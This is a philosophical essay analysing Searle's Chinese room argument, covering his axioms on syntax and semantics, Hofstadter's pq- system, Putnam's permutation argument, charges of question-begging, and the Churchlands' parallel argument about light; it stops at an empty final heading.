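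The chips are good evidence about the early stages of perception. They are weaker evidence about minds, because nobody thinks that a retina sees anything by itself. The Churchlands acknowledge this, saying that the artificial retina does not see because it lacks an artificial thalamus and cortex, the parts of the brain that process a retina's signals further. It was still unknown whether those parts could also work without the brain's chemistry.

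Searle can accept all of this, since he leaves open whether people could build a thinking machine out of silicon chips or vacuum tubes. Mead's chips also fit his argument, because they respond to light through their own physical properties, as a retina does, rather than by running a program that describes a retina. So a whole brain built this way would not be a counterexample to Conclusion 1, even if it could think. The Churchlands' objection counts against Searle's remarks about biochemistry, but those remarks are not among his conclusions.

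### Brains might cause minds by computing

Functionalism is the view that what makes something a mental state is its causes and effects, not what it is made of. A functionalist who is also a computationalist thinks that having the right causes and effects is a matter of running the right program. She can accept Axiom 4 and add that brains cause minds *by computing*. Searle agrees that the brain instantiates a program, but he thinks this is not how it causes mental events.

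She can accept the thirst example. Angiotensin II makes neurons in the hypothalamus fire, and on her view the firing causes thirst because of its place in the brain's program. The brain's causal power is then its ability to run that program. A computer made of beer cans could have the same power, so she can also accept Conclusion 2.

To rule out her view, Searle needs Conclusion 1. Conclusion 3 depends on it in this way:

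1. By Conclusion 2, any artifact that produces a mind must have the power to produce minds.
2. By Conclusion 1, running a program is not enough for a mind.
3. So an artifact cannot get the power to produce minds just by running a program.

Conclusion 4 has a similar derivation:

1. By Axiom 4, human brains produce minds.
2. If they did so solely by running some program, then running it would be enough for a mind.
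3. By Conclusion 1, running a program is not enough for a mind.
4. So human brains do not produce minds solely by running a program.

Axiom 4 adds only that brains cause minds, which functionalists already believe. A functionalist who rejects Axiom 3 has no reason to accept Conclusion 1, and so no reason to accept Conclusions 3 and 4.

The word "solely" also limits Conclusion 4, because the brain's program might still be an essential part of how it produces a mind. Searle was more dismissive in 1980, when he said that nobody had given the slightest reason to think that programs make even a significant contribution to understanding. That may have been fair given the evidence, but it does not follow from his argument.

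Searle's wording makes Conclusion 3 look stronger than it is. He says an artificial brain would have to "duplicate the specific causal powers of brains". Conclusion 2 requires only "equivalent" powers, and the change to "specific" suggests powers particular to neurons and peptides. If "specific causal powers" means anything more than the power to cause minds, the first half of Conclusion 3 does not follow.

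### What minds consist in and what produces them

Conclusions 3 and 4 are about what *produces* minds, whereas strong AI is about what having a mind *consists in*. Even if thinking does not consist in running a program, running a certain program might still cause thinking. For example, flu viruses cause fevers, although having a fever does not consist in having a flu virus.

Conclusion 3 therefore needs the strongest form of Conclusion 1, that no program guarantees a mind even given the laws of nature. Otherwise Searle would be requiring more of programs than of brains, since he claims only that brains *cause* minds.

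A definition cannot support a conclusion that strong. The Chinese room could, because the man in it is subject to our laws of nature. If he could run the program while nothing in the room understood Chinese, then no law of nature would ensure that running the program is always accompanied by understanding. So Conclusion 3 depends on the Chinese room even if Axiom 3 does not.

Searle also has a more direct argument. In 1980 he said that formal properties have no causal powers by themselves, except the power to produce the next stage of the program when the machine is running. He considers a machine's other causal powers irrelevant to the program, since the same program can run on something that lacks them, such as water pipes. This would establish the causal claim if we knew that water pipes running the program had no mind, but a functionalist would not grant that. Searle allows that a computer's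 hardware might give off consciousness, just as it gives off heat. If silicon chips, beer cans and water pipes all did so when, and only when, they ran one particular program, it would be odd to attribute the consciousness to the materials.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a more technical version from 2010, in which Searle says that "same implemented program" picks out a class of systems without reference to any specific physical realisation. He infers that it necessarily leaves out the brain's "biologically specific powers" to cause cognitive processes. But a description can omit a power that everything fitting it must have. We can describe the class of solid balls without mentioning what they are made of, yet all of them roll downhill. Searle could answer that being round is a physical property and being a program is not. That answer relies on Axiom 1, and Axiom 4 does not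 support it.

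## What is meant to show that syntax is not enough for semantics?

Searle says that the Chinese room demonstrated Axiom 3, that the axiom is true by definition "at one level", and that he takes it "as a logical truth", because anyone who tries to imagine the opposite runs into inconsistencies. A logical truth needs no evidence, so if Axiom 3 is one, he doesn't need the Chinese room. The argument from inconsistency is the strongest of the three, but it shows at most that a program does not settle which meaning its symbols have, and it assumes that each thought has a definite meaning.

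### True by definition

Searle explains the definition by contrasting formal elements, "which have no intrinsic meaning or content", with phenomena that do have intrinsic content. Intrinsic meaning is meaning that a thing has by itself. A printed sentence has only derived meaning, which comes from the people who interpret it. In a 1989 paper quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle wrote that formal symbols "by definition, have no meaning" unless someone outside the system gives them meaning.

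The claim that syntax is not enough for semantics could mean only that a formal description leaves meaning out, as when logicians choose their symbols and rules before they supply an interpretation. Nobody in the dispute denies this. But a description can guarantee something it leaves out. The description "solid ball" does not mention rolling downhill, for example, though all solid balls do it.

Searle could instead mean that formal elements are, by definition, things with no meaning of their own. Axiom 3 is then trivially true, but Axiom 1 is open to dispute. Defenders of strong AI agree that programmers can write a program without mentioning meanings, but they do not accept that the symbols in a running program have no meaning of their own.

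### The argument from inconsistency

Searle calls Axiom 3 a logical truth in his reply to the Churchlands, who accuse him of begging the question. But the claim he defends there is that uninterpreted formal symbols are "not identical to" mental contents, which is weaker than the axiom. Being a square is not identical to having four sides, for example, but it still guarantees having four sides. The argument he then gives, however, would support the stronger claim if it worked.

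Searle supposes that undetectable Chinese thinking really is going on in the room, and asks what turns the symbol shuffling into thoughts with those particular contents. In his example, the bored man interprets the symbols as chess moves, while the onlooker interprets them as stock-market predictions. The full argument is as follows.

1. Suppose that running the program is enough by itself for a thought about favourite colours.
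2. Then anything that runs the program has a thought about favourite colours.
3. People can read the same symbols and steps as a conversation about colours, as a game of chess or as stock-market predictions.
4. The symbols and rules are the same on every reading, so nothing formal makes one reading right and the others wrong.
5. A thought about favourite colours is definitely about colours, and not about chess.
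6. So something other than the symbols and rules must make the thought about colours, which contradicts step 1.

Searle considers the reply that the programmers were Chinese speakers who designed the system to process Chinese information. This doesn't help strong AI, because somebody else could have written the same program for another purpose. If the programmers' intentions made the difference, the meaning would come from them and not from the program.

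These steps don't depend on the man's ignorance of Chinese. A native speaker in the room could read the symbols as chess moves. The argument requires only some symbols, some rules and more than one reading, so a much simpler system would also work.

### The pq- system

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, devised a suitable system for *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), his book about how meaning and minds could arise from formal rules. Its only symbols are p, q and the hyphen. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Meaning and Form in Mathematics*, from a 2007 course on the book, gives the rules. If x is any row of hyphens, then `xp-qx-` is a starting string. From any string `xpyqz` that one already has, where y and z are also rows of hyphens, one may write `xpy-qz-`. For example:

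- With two hyphens for x, the starting string is `--p-q---`.
- Using the rule once gives `--p--q----`.
- Using it again gives `--p---q-----`.

One can derive a string of this shape exactly when the first two rows together have as many hyphens as the third. So it is natural to read p as "plus" and q as "equals", and the last string then means that 2 plus 3 equals 5. But Hofstadter points out that one can also read p as "equals" and q as "taken from". The same string then means that 2 equals 3 taken from 5, and every derivable string is still true.

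A defender of strong AI could object that these are two ways of stating one fact, since x + y = z exactly when x = z − y. But other readings are about different numbers. If a row of n hyphens stands for 2ⁿ, so that two hyphens stand for 4 and three for 8, and p means "times", then the derivable strings are again exactly the true ones, because 2ˣ × 2ʸ = 2ˣ⁺ʸ.

| Reading | The three rows of hyphens | p | q | `--p---q-----` |
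|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 2, 3, 5 | plus | equals | 2 plus 3 equals 5 |
| Subtraction | 2, 3, 5 | equals | taken from | 2 equals 3 taken from 5 |
| Powers of two | 4, 8, 32 | times | equals | 4 times 8 equals 32 |

Hofstadter concludes, contrary to Searle, that formal symbols "cannot avoid taking on 'meaning' of sorts, at least if an isomorphism is found". An isomorphism is a matching between two structures that preserves the relations among their parts, such as the one between the system's strings and the true sums. The second reading does not trouble him, because additions and subtractions also match each other, and he thinks it is silly to ask which reading is *the* meaning.

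Hofstadter is right that not every reading works. If p is read as "horse", for example, the strings no longer match any set of facts. The match with addition also exists whether or not anyone notices it. But Searle's argument is about thoughts. A child can think that 2 plus 3 equals 5 without thinking that 4 times 8 equals 32, and she may not know how to multiply. A system that matches both facts equally well does not explain which one she is thinking of.

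### Do longer and richer programs have fewer readings?

McCarthy thinks that fewer interpretations of a text remain possible as it gets longer, and he illustrates this with a cipher in which each letter stands for another. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to rearrange the alphabet, so identifying the right one takes about 88 bits, or yes-or-no answers. A letter could carry up to 4.7 bits if all letters were equally likely and independent, but McCarthy puts written English at about one bit per letter. The difference, about 3.7 bits per letter, lets a codebreaker reject wrong solutions. Dividing 88 by 3.7 gives about 24 letters, close to McCarthy's figure of 20.

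He thinks children depend on this redundancy to learn to speak. If Searle were right, the words a child hears and the gestures it sees would fit other interpretations equally well, and the child could never settle on the right one. He challenged Searle to take a page of conversation from a Chinese novel and devise a language in which the same page is a stock-market prediction. In his drafts he also asked whether Searle could alter a Chinese-English dictionary so that a whole chapter still made sense but meant something quite different. He expected that Searle could change only a few rare words.

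McCarthy's drafts extend the argument to minds. He imagines a scientist who can observe the memory of a program that converses in Chinese. The scientist interprets parts of the memory as beliefs and goals, and finds that the program mostly does what it believes will achieve its goals. McCarthy thinks a substantially different set of beliefs and goals is about as likely to explain the behaviour equally well as all the air in a room is to collect at one end. He admitted that nobody could test this, because no AI system of the time could hold a sensible general conversation.

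McCarthy is probably right about how people would interpret such a system. But a codebreaker already knows English and expects the message to make sense in it, and she does not get this knowledge from the cipher. Elsewhere in the course, MIT OpenCourseWare attributes to Hofstadter the conjecture that an object has meaning to the extent that it acts on intelligence in a predictable way. A long Chinese text easily meets this condition, but Searle would call its meaning derived because it depends on how intelligent readers respond.

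Length also makes no difference in the pq- system. One can derive arbitrarily long strings, and the reading in powers of two fits them all. A richer system makes this reading more awkward but does not rule it out. Suppose we add a symbol t for multiplication, with rules that let us derive `--t---q------`, meaning that 2 times 3 equals 6. On the powers-of-two reading, t has to stand for an operation that turns 4 and 8 into 64. Raising 4 to the power 3, because 8 is 2³, does this, but the operation has no everyday name.

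### Putnam's permutation argument

Hilary Putnam, one of the founders of the computational theory of mind, showed in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) that rival readings are always available. Take any language and the collection of things it is about. Choose a permutation π, which pairs each thing x with a thing π(x) in the same collection, leaving nothing out and using nothing twice. Then reinterpret the language in these steps:

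1. If a name referred to x, let it now refer to π(x).
2. If a predicate, such as "is a city", applied to x, let it now apply to π(x). Treat relations in the same way.
3. A simple sentence is true when its predicate applies to the thing its name refers to. Both have moved together, so the sentence is true now exactly when it was true before.
4. "All" and "some" still cover the same collection, so longer sentences also stay true or false as they were.

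For example, let π swap Paris and Rome and leave everything else alone. "Paris" now refers to Rome, and "is the capital of France" now applies only to Rome, so "Paris is the capital of France" is still true. Every other sentence about the two cities also keeps its truth value. McCarthy expected the rules for a rival reading to grow as long as the text, but this one needs only one extra instruction, however long the text is. He could say that any sensible reader would prefer the simpler interpretation, but that again relies on a reader.

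The result supports step 4 of Searle's argument, but it also applies to English. If rival readings were enough to show that symbols mean nothing, then Searle's own words would mean nothing. Searle answered this in a 1987 paper about W. V. Quine, who held that a speaker's behaviour can never settle whether a word refers to rabbits or to undetached parts of rabbits. Searle replied that each of us knows from our own case which of these we mean. If so, something other than form fixes what people mean, as his argument requires. But he bases this on knowledge of his own mind rather than on any inconsistency in the opposite view.

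### Many meanings or none?

Even if no program fixes a unique meaning, it doesn't follow that a program cannot guarantee any meaning at all. Running a program might guarantee having some thoughts without determining which ones, just as being a physical object guarantees having some size but no particular size. Searle asks whether the system is giving off a Chinese semantics, a chess semantics "or both simultaneously", but he never explains what would be wrong with both. A system with both would be strange, but not contradictory.

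This gap matters less to Melnyk's version of the derivation, because that version concerns a particular thought. To show that no program guarantees thinking about Vienna, Searle needs only to show that every program leaves open whether the thought is about Vienna or something else. Saying that a program guarantees some thoughts or other would also be a poor defence of strong AI, because its supporters wanted to explain how a machine understands a particular story about a hamburger.

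One can also object that a possible reading is not always a possible meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a photo of Turing, which is still of Turing even if someone mistakes it for a photo of another man. Perhaps the onlooker who sees stock-market predictions is also mistaken. But the photo is of Turing because light from Turing produced it, and an identical-looking photo could be of his double. If meaning works like this, it depends on causes outside the program, so the objection doesn't help someone who thinks the program alone is enough.

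The philosopher Jerome Wakefield argued in 2003 that Searle should rely on indeterminacy instead of the Chinese room. He interpreted computationalism as a scientific theory of what content essentially is. Such theories often give surprising results in unusual cases, so a strong feeling that the man in the room understands nothing does not refute one. Wakefield thought indeterminacy was a more serious problem, because a computationalist who cannot say what fixes a thought's content cannot explain the ordinary difference between having a thought and merely manipulating symbols. He accepted that computationalists might still find an answer.

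Wakefield's argument depends on the assumption that thoughts have fairly definite contents, which he calls arguable but plausible. Step 5 of Searle's argument requires the same assumption. A computationalist who denies it must say there is no fact about whether someone is thinking about colours or chess. That is hard to believe about one's own thoughts, but it is not a contradiction.

### The room as evidence

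Searle uses the Chinese room, in which a man follows one program without understanding Chinese, to support a claim about every possible program. A single case can support a general claim, as when a geometer proves something about all triangles by drawing just one and using nothing special about it. The Chinese room could work in the same way if the reason the man doesn't understand Chinese had nothing to do with which program he follows.

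Searle's reason is that the man cannot learn what any of the symbols mean just by handling them, which is very close to Axiom 3 itself. Searle writes that "we know independently" that manipulating symbols does not guarantee meaning, and calls this "the principle on which the Chinese room argument works". If the argument relies on the principle, it cannot also be evidence for it. Searle relies on the principle again when he answers people who say that the whole room understands Chinese. He says that shuffling symbols gives neither the man nor the room access to their meanings.

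If we treat the Chinese room story as a test case, the man in it would report that he understands nothing. According to the encyclopedia, Hauser objected in 2002 that the man could seem to himself to understand nothing and still understand. He compared the inference from seeming to being with Descartes' inference that he could exist without a body because he could imagine himself without one. The objection is logically fair, but the man's report is probably right, since he could not order a meal in Chinese or explain what he had just written.

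Searle's report that he does not understand Chinese tells us much less about whether anything else does. The philosopher David Cole pointed out that Searle says little about what the conversation covers. Schank's program answered a few questions about restaurants, but people could ask the room how tall it is or what it had for breakfast. The answers would not describe Searle or draw on his beliefs and memories. Cole adds that one program could answer questions in both Chinese and Korean, with different memories and opinions in each language. As with the second personality that McCarthy imagined, any understanding here would belong to somebody other than Searle, though Cole has not shown that there is any.

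The evidence also depends on which program is considered. Searle considered a program that simulates every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain, and imagined the man running it by opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes arranged like the neurons. He thought it obvious that nothing there understands Chinese. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, this judgment no longer depends on what the man notices about himself, because he only helps the water flow. It relies instead on the intuition that plumbing does not think. The two programs therefore need different kinds of support, and Axiom 3 applies to infinitely many programs.

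Some philosophers reject the Chinese room example without supporting computationalism. In *Fear and loathing (and other intentional states) in Searle's chinese room*, Dale Jacquette concludes that the room is "ineffective as a counterexample" and poses no real threat to artificial intelligence. Yet he holds that intentionality is a primitive relation that can't be reduced to anything else.

### Dennett's charge of confusion

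The philosopher Daniel Dennett further objected in 1987 that Searle had apparently confused the claim that nobody can derive semantics from syntax with the claim that nobody can derive *consciousness* of semantics from syntax. Having a state that means something is different from being aware of what it means. A dog that wants its dinner has a desire about dinner, but it probably has no idea that its desires are about anything.

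Searle's 1990 wording fits the charge. Just before he states Axiom 3, he says that having the syntax is not sufficient for having the semantics, and in the next sentence he says that manipulating symbols does not guarantee "knowledge of what they mean". The room story is about this knowledge. The man does not know what the symbols mean, but that leaves open whether they mean something in the system he is running.

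Searle can reply that the two claims are closely connected, since he holds that a state with intrinsic intentionality must be at least potentially conscious. But this is a separate theory about minds, and neither the definition of syntax nor the story of the room supports it. Fred Dretske, for example, thought that a state can carry information about the world whether or not anyone is aware of it. Dennett goes further and denies that intrinsic intentionality exists. He thinks we attribute beliefs to people, animals and machines because it helps us predict what they will do. One can accept Dennett's charge of confusion without accepting this view.

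The charge does not directly affect the chess argument, because that argument is about what fixes a symbol's meaning, regardless of who is aware of that meaning. But the argument depends on thoughts having definite contents, and Searle believes they do because he is aware of the contents of his own thoughts.

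## Does the third axiom beg the question?

Searle begs the question when he simply asserts that Axiom 3 is a logical truth. Some of his arguments for it start from premises that a defender of strong AI can accept, but they support only a weaker claim than the axiom.

### The Churchlands' charge

Churchland and Churchland use "classical AI" to mean the attempt to make machines think by having them change structured symbols according to rules. They say this project rests on the hypothesis that the right internal "dance" of symbols, "appropriately connected to inputs and outputs", can produce the same cognitive states people have. Because Axiom 3 denies that symbols are enough, they say that assuming it is "tantamount to begging the question" against classical AI.

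They support the charge by arguing that Axiom 3 already carries "90 percent of the weight" of the almost identical Conclusion 1. Replacing "syntax by itself" with "programs" and "semantics" with "minds" turns Axiom 3 into Conclusion 1. Axioms 1 and 2 supply the other 10 percent by justifying these two replacements.

The Churchlands write, "Perhaps this axiom is true," but they argue that Searle can't claim to know that it is. They are not defending their own view of the mind. They think classical AI has poor prospects, because its programs were slow at tasks such as recognising objects and brains work differently.

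They even agree with Searle that the Chinese room does not understand Chinese. This is a problem for them because if the room runs the program without understanding Chinese, then running that program is not sufficient for understanding Chinese. They can avoid this conclusion only if they think the room probably does not understand Chinese, but don't think the story proves it. That is probably what they mean, since they say that their reasons for doubting classical AI are very different from Searle's.

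### When an argument begs the question

Anyone who denies the conclusion of a valid argument must deny at least one of its premises, and in this sense the premises of every valid argument contain its conclusion. The derivation of Conclusion 1 is valid once its terms are tightened, so a defender of strong AI who accepts the other two axioms has to reject Axiom 3, but this is not a fault in the argument.

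An argument can also rest mainly on one premise without being faulty. Suppose a lawyer argues that nobody who was in Lisbon on Tuesday robbed the bank in London, that Ann was in Lisbon on Tuesday, and so she did not rob the bank. The argument depends almost entirely on the premise about Ann. If the lawyer has film of Ann at a hotel in Lisbon that day, the prosecutor has a good reason to accept the premise, whatever she thought about Ann before. But if the lawyer's only reason for placing Ann in Lisbon is that she would never rob a bank, the argument begs the question, because the prosecutor has no reason to accept the premise unless she already accepts the conclusion.

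The lawyer uses the same words in both cases, so one can't tell whether an argument begs the question just by reading it. The Churchlands' "90 percent" comparison therefore shows only that Axiom 3 needs support. Whether Searle begs the question depends on what support he has for it. It doesn't depend on whether the axiom is true, since Ann may have been in Lisbon even if her lawyer has given no good reason to think so.

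### Does Searle give an independent reason?

Searle defends Axiom 3 by appealing to the definition of "formal", but this only moves the disputed assumption to Axiom 1, so his opponent still has no reason to accept both axioms. Similarly, "atom" once meant something that nobody could split. By that definition nobody has ever split an atom, but the things chemists call atoms turned out to be splittable.

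Searle tells the Churchlands that he spent little time arguing for the third axiom because he takes it to be a logical truth. If it is, the charge of begging the question fails, since everyone has reason to accept a logical truth. But the claim he defends in this reply is that *uninterpreted* formal symbols are not identical to mental contents, and a computationalist can accept that. She can say that when the right program runs, its symbols have meaning because of how they are organised, so they are not uninterpreted.

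Denying a logical truth leads to a contradiction. Suppose a computationalist says that believing it is raining consists in being in a certain computational state. To derive a contradiction from this, Searle would have to add that no computational state is about anything by itself, which she denies. Her view may be false, but it isn't contradictory. Shaffer adds that Searle cannot simply assert the axiom as a logical truth, because the Chinese room was supposed to prove it.

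The Churchlands add that intelligent people have often found true identifications inconceivable. The eighteenth-century philosopher George Berkeley found it unintelligible that compression waves in the air could by themselves be enough for sound. The poets William Blake and Johann Wolfgang von Goethe could not conceive that small particles could be enough for light. Even in the twentieth century, some people could not imagine that lifeless matter, however organised, could be enough for life.

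In his *Three Dialogues* (1713), Berkeley argued that people see or feel motion, so if sound were a motion in the air, nobody would ever have heard a sound. The apparent contradiction depends on the assumption that nobody can hear a motion, but someone who thinks that sound is a motion in the air believes that people hear motions all the time. Searle's claim to have found an inconsistency fails in the same way if it assumes that symbols cannot have contents of their own.

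Axiom 3 may still be true despite these cases, since some things that seem impossible are impossible. But the cases show that Searle has to derive the contradiction from claims his opponent accepts. The chess argument comes closest to doing this. Its premise is that thoughts have definite contents, which a computationalist has reason to believe about her own thoughts, whatever she believes about programs. So it does not beg the question, though it supports a weaker claim than the axiom.

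**The Chinese room.** According to Searle, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, one can test any theory of mind by asking what it would be like if one's own mind worked as the theory claims. This makes the Chinese room look like the independent reason he needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the test roughly as follows:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it comes to understand Chinese.
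2. Searle could run this program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

This argument does not use Axiom 3. Strong AI makes a prediction about a person, who can check it without any theory of syntax and semantics.

Hauser thinks the test begs the question because Searle trusts the man's own impression that he understands nothing, and functionalists don't give such impressions special authority. Hauser concludes that the result follows only if we already assume that thought consists in private experience. This conclusion is too strong, because a functionalist can count the man's inability to explain what he has written as evidence about *him* without giving his impressions special authority.

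Searle has more trouble with the reply that the whole room understands Chinese, even though the man doesn't. One of his answers is that shuffling symbols doesn't give the room access to their meanings either, but this restates Axiom 3, so it begs the question. His other answer is that he could memorise the rule book and do everything in his head, so the whole system would be inside him. This doesn't use Axiom 3, but it assumes that nothing inside a person can understand what the person does not. Copeland's counterexample, cited in the encyclopedia, is that parts of our brains solve tensor equations so that we can catch cricket balls, although most of us couldn't solve the equations ourselves.

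Shaffer argues that defenders of the whole-room reply also beg the question if they say that the room understands Chinese simply because its operations match a Chinese speaker's. This is a fair criticism of anyone who offers the reply as proof that the room understands. But Searle's opponent doesn't need to prove that. Searle's argument requires that nothing in the room understands, and she only has to point out that he has given no reason to believe this.

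Hauser also notices that Searle uses the Chinese room story and the third axiom to support each other. Searle could avoid this circularity, because the man's ignorance of Chinese is evidence that doesn't depend on the axiom. But that evidence is only about the man, and Searle relies on the axiom to extend it to the room.

### Critics who accept the axiom

The philosopher Tim Crane thinks that Searle's argument begs the question because it in effect just denies the central thesis of AI, that thinking is formal symbol manipulation, though he also thinks Searle is right to deny it. This position is consistent, because a true premise can still beg the question. But if Crane has a reason for the denial that defenders of strong AI could accept, adding that reason to Searle's derivation would stop it from begging the question. His verdict therefore applies to the argument as Searle gives it, which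 other people might be able to repair.

Hauser, who rejects the derivation for other reasons, does not dispute Axiom 3 either. He says that Quine, Putnam and Wittgenstein, among others, have argued persuasively that syntax is insufficient for semantics. These arguments are independent of Searle's, so they could answer the Churchlands' charge. But Hauser thinks they apply to people as much as to computers. His example is a cherry farmer who keeps his accounts in a spreadsheet. Nobody doubts in practice that "cherry" refers to cherries in both the spreadsheet and the farmer's conversation, but Hauser says one can raise the same theoretical doubts about the farmer's own thoughts as about the spreadsheet. So a defender of strong AI could accept these arguments for the axiom and ask why they don't also show that the farmer has no mind. Searle would have to answer that people have something besides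 syntax that fixes what they mean, and Hauser thinks nobody has shown that computers couldn't have it too.

In *Chinese Rooms and Linguistic Knowledge*, McGinn considers it too obvious to need an elaborate thought experiment that someone can arrange words into patterns, like the pieces of a jigsaw, without knowing what they mean. He suggests calling Searle's case the "Syntactic Impotence argument", and his response to it is "Yep, so what?" He thinks human beings are machines, so a machine can certainly think. McGinn is right that everyone accepts the point about jigsaws. But that point concerns what a person can fail to know while arranging words. It does not settle the question strong AI raises, which is whether a particular, very complicated pattern of changes would amount to understanding.

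People who find Axiom 3 obvious are unlikely to notice that it needs an argument. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supporters of the Chinese room argument have often found it so decisive that they suspected its critics of insincerity, while critics have seen it as closer to a religious diatribe. If only Searle's supporters find Axiom 3 obvious, they cannot use it to refute his critics without arguing for it.

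### Do the two sides disagree about the same claim?

Axiom 3 is about syntax "by itself", but the Churchlands' hypothesis is about symbols "appropriately connected to inputs and outputs". Whether the axiom contradicts the hypothesis depends on what these connections are.

Searle's definition of strong AI includes "the right inputs and outputs". These could be symbols, such as strings that people type in and strings that the machine prints, as they are in the Chinese room. If so, strong AI is the hypothesis that symbols and rules are enough, and Axiom 3 contradicts it.

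But the connections could instead be causal links to the things the symbols are about, through cameras, microphones and mechanical arms. A machine with such links has more than syntax, so the axiom and the hypothesis could both be true. Searle would then not be begging the question against classical AI, but he wouldn't be refuting it either, because Conclusion 1 is only about what programs do by themselves.

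The Churchlands' article fits both interpretations. They point out that Turing did not need to restrict his test to typed messages, because a machine that used vision and real speech would still be computing a function from inputs to outputs, only a more complicated one. This suggests that sensors matter because they give the program more to work on, rather than because they give its symbols meaning. The Churchlands also describe Searle's target as the idea that manipulating symbols by rules could *constitute* conscious intelligence, without mentioning any connections to the world. They probably mean to defend a hypothesis that Axiom 3 contradicts, but a defender of classical AI could choose the other interpretation.

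Searle had already considered that interpretation in 1980. He replied that anyone who adds causal relations to the outside world "tacitly concedes" that cognition is not only formal symbol manipulation. He also argued that adding them would not help. He imagined putting the room inside a robot, so that some of the Chinese symbols came from a television camera and others moved the robot's arms and legs. The man inside would still only be following rules. This version of the story is meant to support the stronger claim that syntax *together with* causal links is not enough for understanding. Axiom 3 does not cover that claim, which many philosophers who accept the axiom reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Crane among those who have held that a computer in a robot body could understand language.

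### Who has to prove what?

In 1988, Searle demanded that his critics specify which axiom or step they reject. The demand is reasonable, and the Churchlands meet it by rejecting Axiom 3. Searle then has to support the axiom, because he claims to have a "simple and decisive refutation" of strong AI. His opponents don't have to prove that strong AI is true to point out that he has not refuted it.

Searle points out that strong AI is the claim that anything running the right program *must* think, not that it *might*, but this does not shift the burden. The Churchlands can accept his definition and still say that strong AI might be true. In 1990, nobody knew whether Fermat's last theorem was true, although everybody knew that if it was true, it was necessarily true. Similarly, someone can believe that, for all anyone knows, running the right program guarantees a mind.

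Supporters of strong AI have the same burden when they argue for their own view. Hauser thinks that many cognitive scientists rely on an argument like this one, in which a universal Turing machine is a machine that can carry out any computation:

1. Thinking is a kind of computation.
2. Universal Turing machines can compute anything that is computable.
3. Digital computers are universal Turing machines, apart from limits on their performance.
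4. So digital computers can think.

Searle has no reason to accept step 1 unless he already accepts that running a program can amount to thinking. Without independent support for that step, the argument begs the question against him, just as he begs the question against the argument's supporters by asserting Axiom 3 without defending it.

The Churchlands want scientific research to settle the dispute, but they don't specify what result would do so. They agree with Searle that passing the Turing test is not enough for conscious intelligence, so a perfect conversation in Chinese would not settle it. They say nobody yet knows how the brain manages meaning, and that a theory based on the brain may force people to revise the intuitions behind Searle's argument. That is a good reason to be cautious about Axiom 3, but such a theory could also confirm the axiom.

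## Does the parallel argument about light refute Searle's?

The parallel argument weakens the case for Axiom 3, but it doesn't show that the axiom is false. Churchland and Churchland wrote an argument with the same form as Searle's, supported by a similar story, that concludes electricity and magnetism are not enough for light. Since light is an electromagnetic wave, something in that argument must be wrong, and they think the same thing is wrong with Searle's.

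### The two arguments side by side

| | Searle | The parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Axiom 1 | Programs are formal. | Electricity and magnetism are forces. |
| Axiom 2 | Human minds have contents. | The essential property of light is luminance. |
| Axiom 3 | Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of nor sufficient for semantics. | Forces by themselves are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for luminance. |
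| Conclusion 1 | Programs are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for minds. | Electricity and magnetism are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for light. |

The argument about light needs the same repair as Searle's. Its first axiom has to mean that electricity and magnetism are nothing more than forces. The argument is then valid, but its conclusion is false, so at least one axiom must be false, and the Churchlands reject the third.

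The axiom that forces are not sufficient for luminance is obviously true if it means only that *some* forces come without luminance, since a magnet on a fridge door exerts a force and gives no light. But Maxwell never claimed that every magnet gives off light. To refute him, the axiom has to mean that *no* arrangement or motion of forces is enough for luminance, which is false. Searle's third axiom has the same weak and strong readings, and in both arguments it is easy to accept the strong one because the weak one is obvious.

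The Churchlands don't define "luminance", which could mean either whatever makes something light or the brightness that an observer sees. If it means visible brightness, Axiom 3 is true, since a wave crossing empty space doesn't look bright to anyone. But then Axiom 2 is false, because starlight is light before it reaches an eye. The parallel works only if "luminance" has the first meaning throughout, just as Searle's argument works only if "semantics" keeps one meaning.

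### The man with the magnet

The physicist James Clerk Maxwell suggested in 1864 that light and electromagnetic waves are the same thing. The Churchlands set their story shortly afterwards, before people fully appreciated how closely the properties of the two match. A critic of Maxwell describes a man in a dark room who pumps a bar magnet or a charged object up and down. According to Maxwell's theory of "artificial luminance", as the critic calls it, the man is sending out electromagnetic waves, so the room should be luminous. The critic objects that anyone who has played with magnets knows that moving them produces no light, and finds it inconceivable that just moving forces around could make real luminance.

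Maxwell might first answer that the man is too slow by a factor of 10¹⁵. Suppose the man moves the magnet up and down once a second. Visible light has a frequency of roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ cycles a second, so he would have to move it 500 trillion times as fast, which is 10¹⁵ to the nearest power of ten. The wavelength, or distance from one crest to the next, is the speed of light divided by the frequency:

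- For the magnet, 3 × 10⁸ metres per second divided by 1 cycle per second gives 3 × 10⁸ metres. This is 300,000 kilometres, more than three quarters of the distance to the Moon.
- For visible light, 3 × 10⁸ divided by 5 × 10¹⁴ gives 6 × 10⁻⁷ metres, or 0.0006 millimetres. Light of this wavelength looks orange.

Human eyes cannot respond to the magnet's waves, which are far too long and weak. The man couldn't make them visible by waving the magnet faster, because swinging it 10 centimetres each way at the frequency of visible light would mean moving it about a million times faster than light.

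The critic replies impatiently that frequency has nothing to do with it, because the room already contains everything that Maxwell's theory says is essential to light. Maxwell could then insist, correctly, that the room really is bathed in luminance too feeble for anyone to see. The Churchlands expect that people in the 1860s would have laughed and told him that it was pitch-black in there. They think he can only make three points:

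- The critic's third axiom is false, and it begs the question even though it seems plausible.
- The dark room shows nothing of interest about the nature of light.
- Only continuing research can settle whether electromagnetic waves, under the right conditions, behave exactly as light does.

The Churchlands recommend the same response to supporters of classical AI. However, the real Maxwell had better evidence than the story suggests. He had used electrical measurements to calculate how fast electromagnetic waves should travel, and the result was close to the measured speed of light. In the late 1880s, Heinrich Hertz produced such waves with electrical equipment and showed that they reflect and bend as light does. Supporters of strong AI had no comparable evidence in 1990, since no theory of programs had predicted a measured property of meaning. This lack of evidence is a reason not to be confident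 that strong AI is true, but it doesn't refute strong AI.

### What a parody can show

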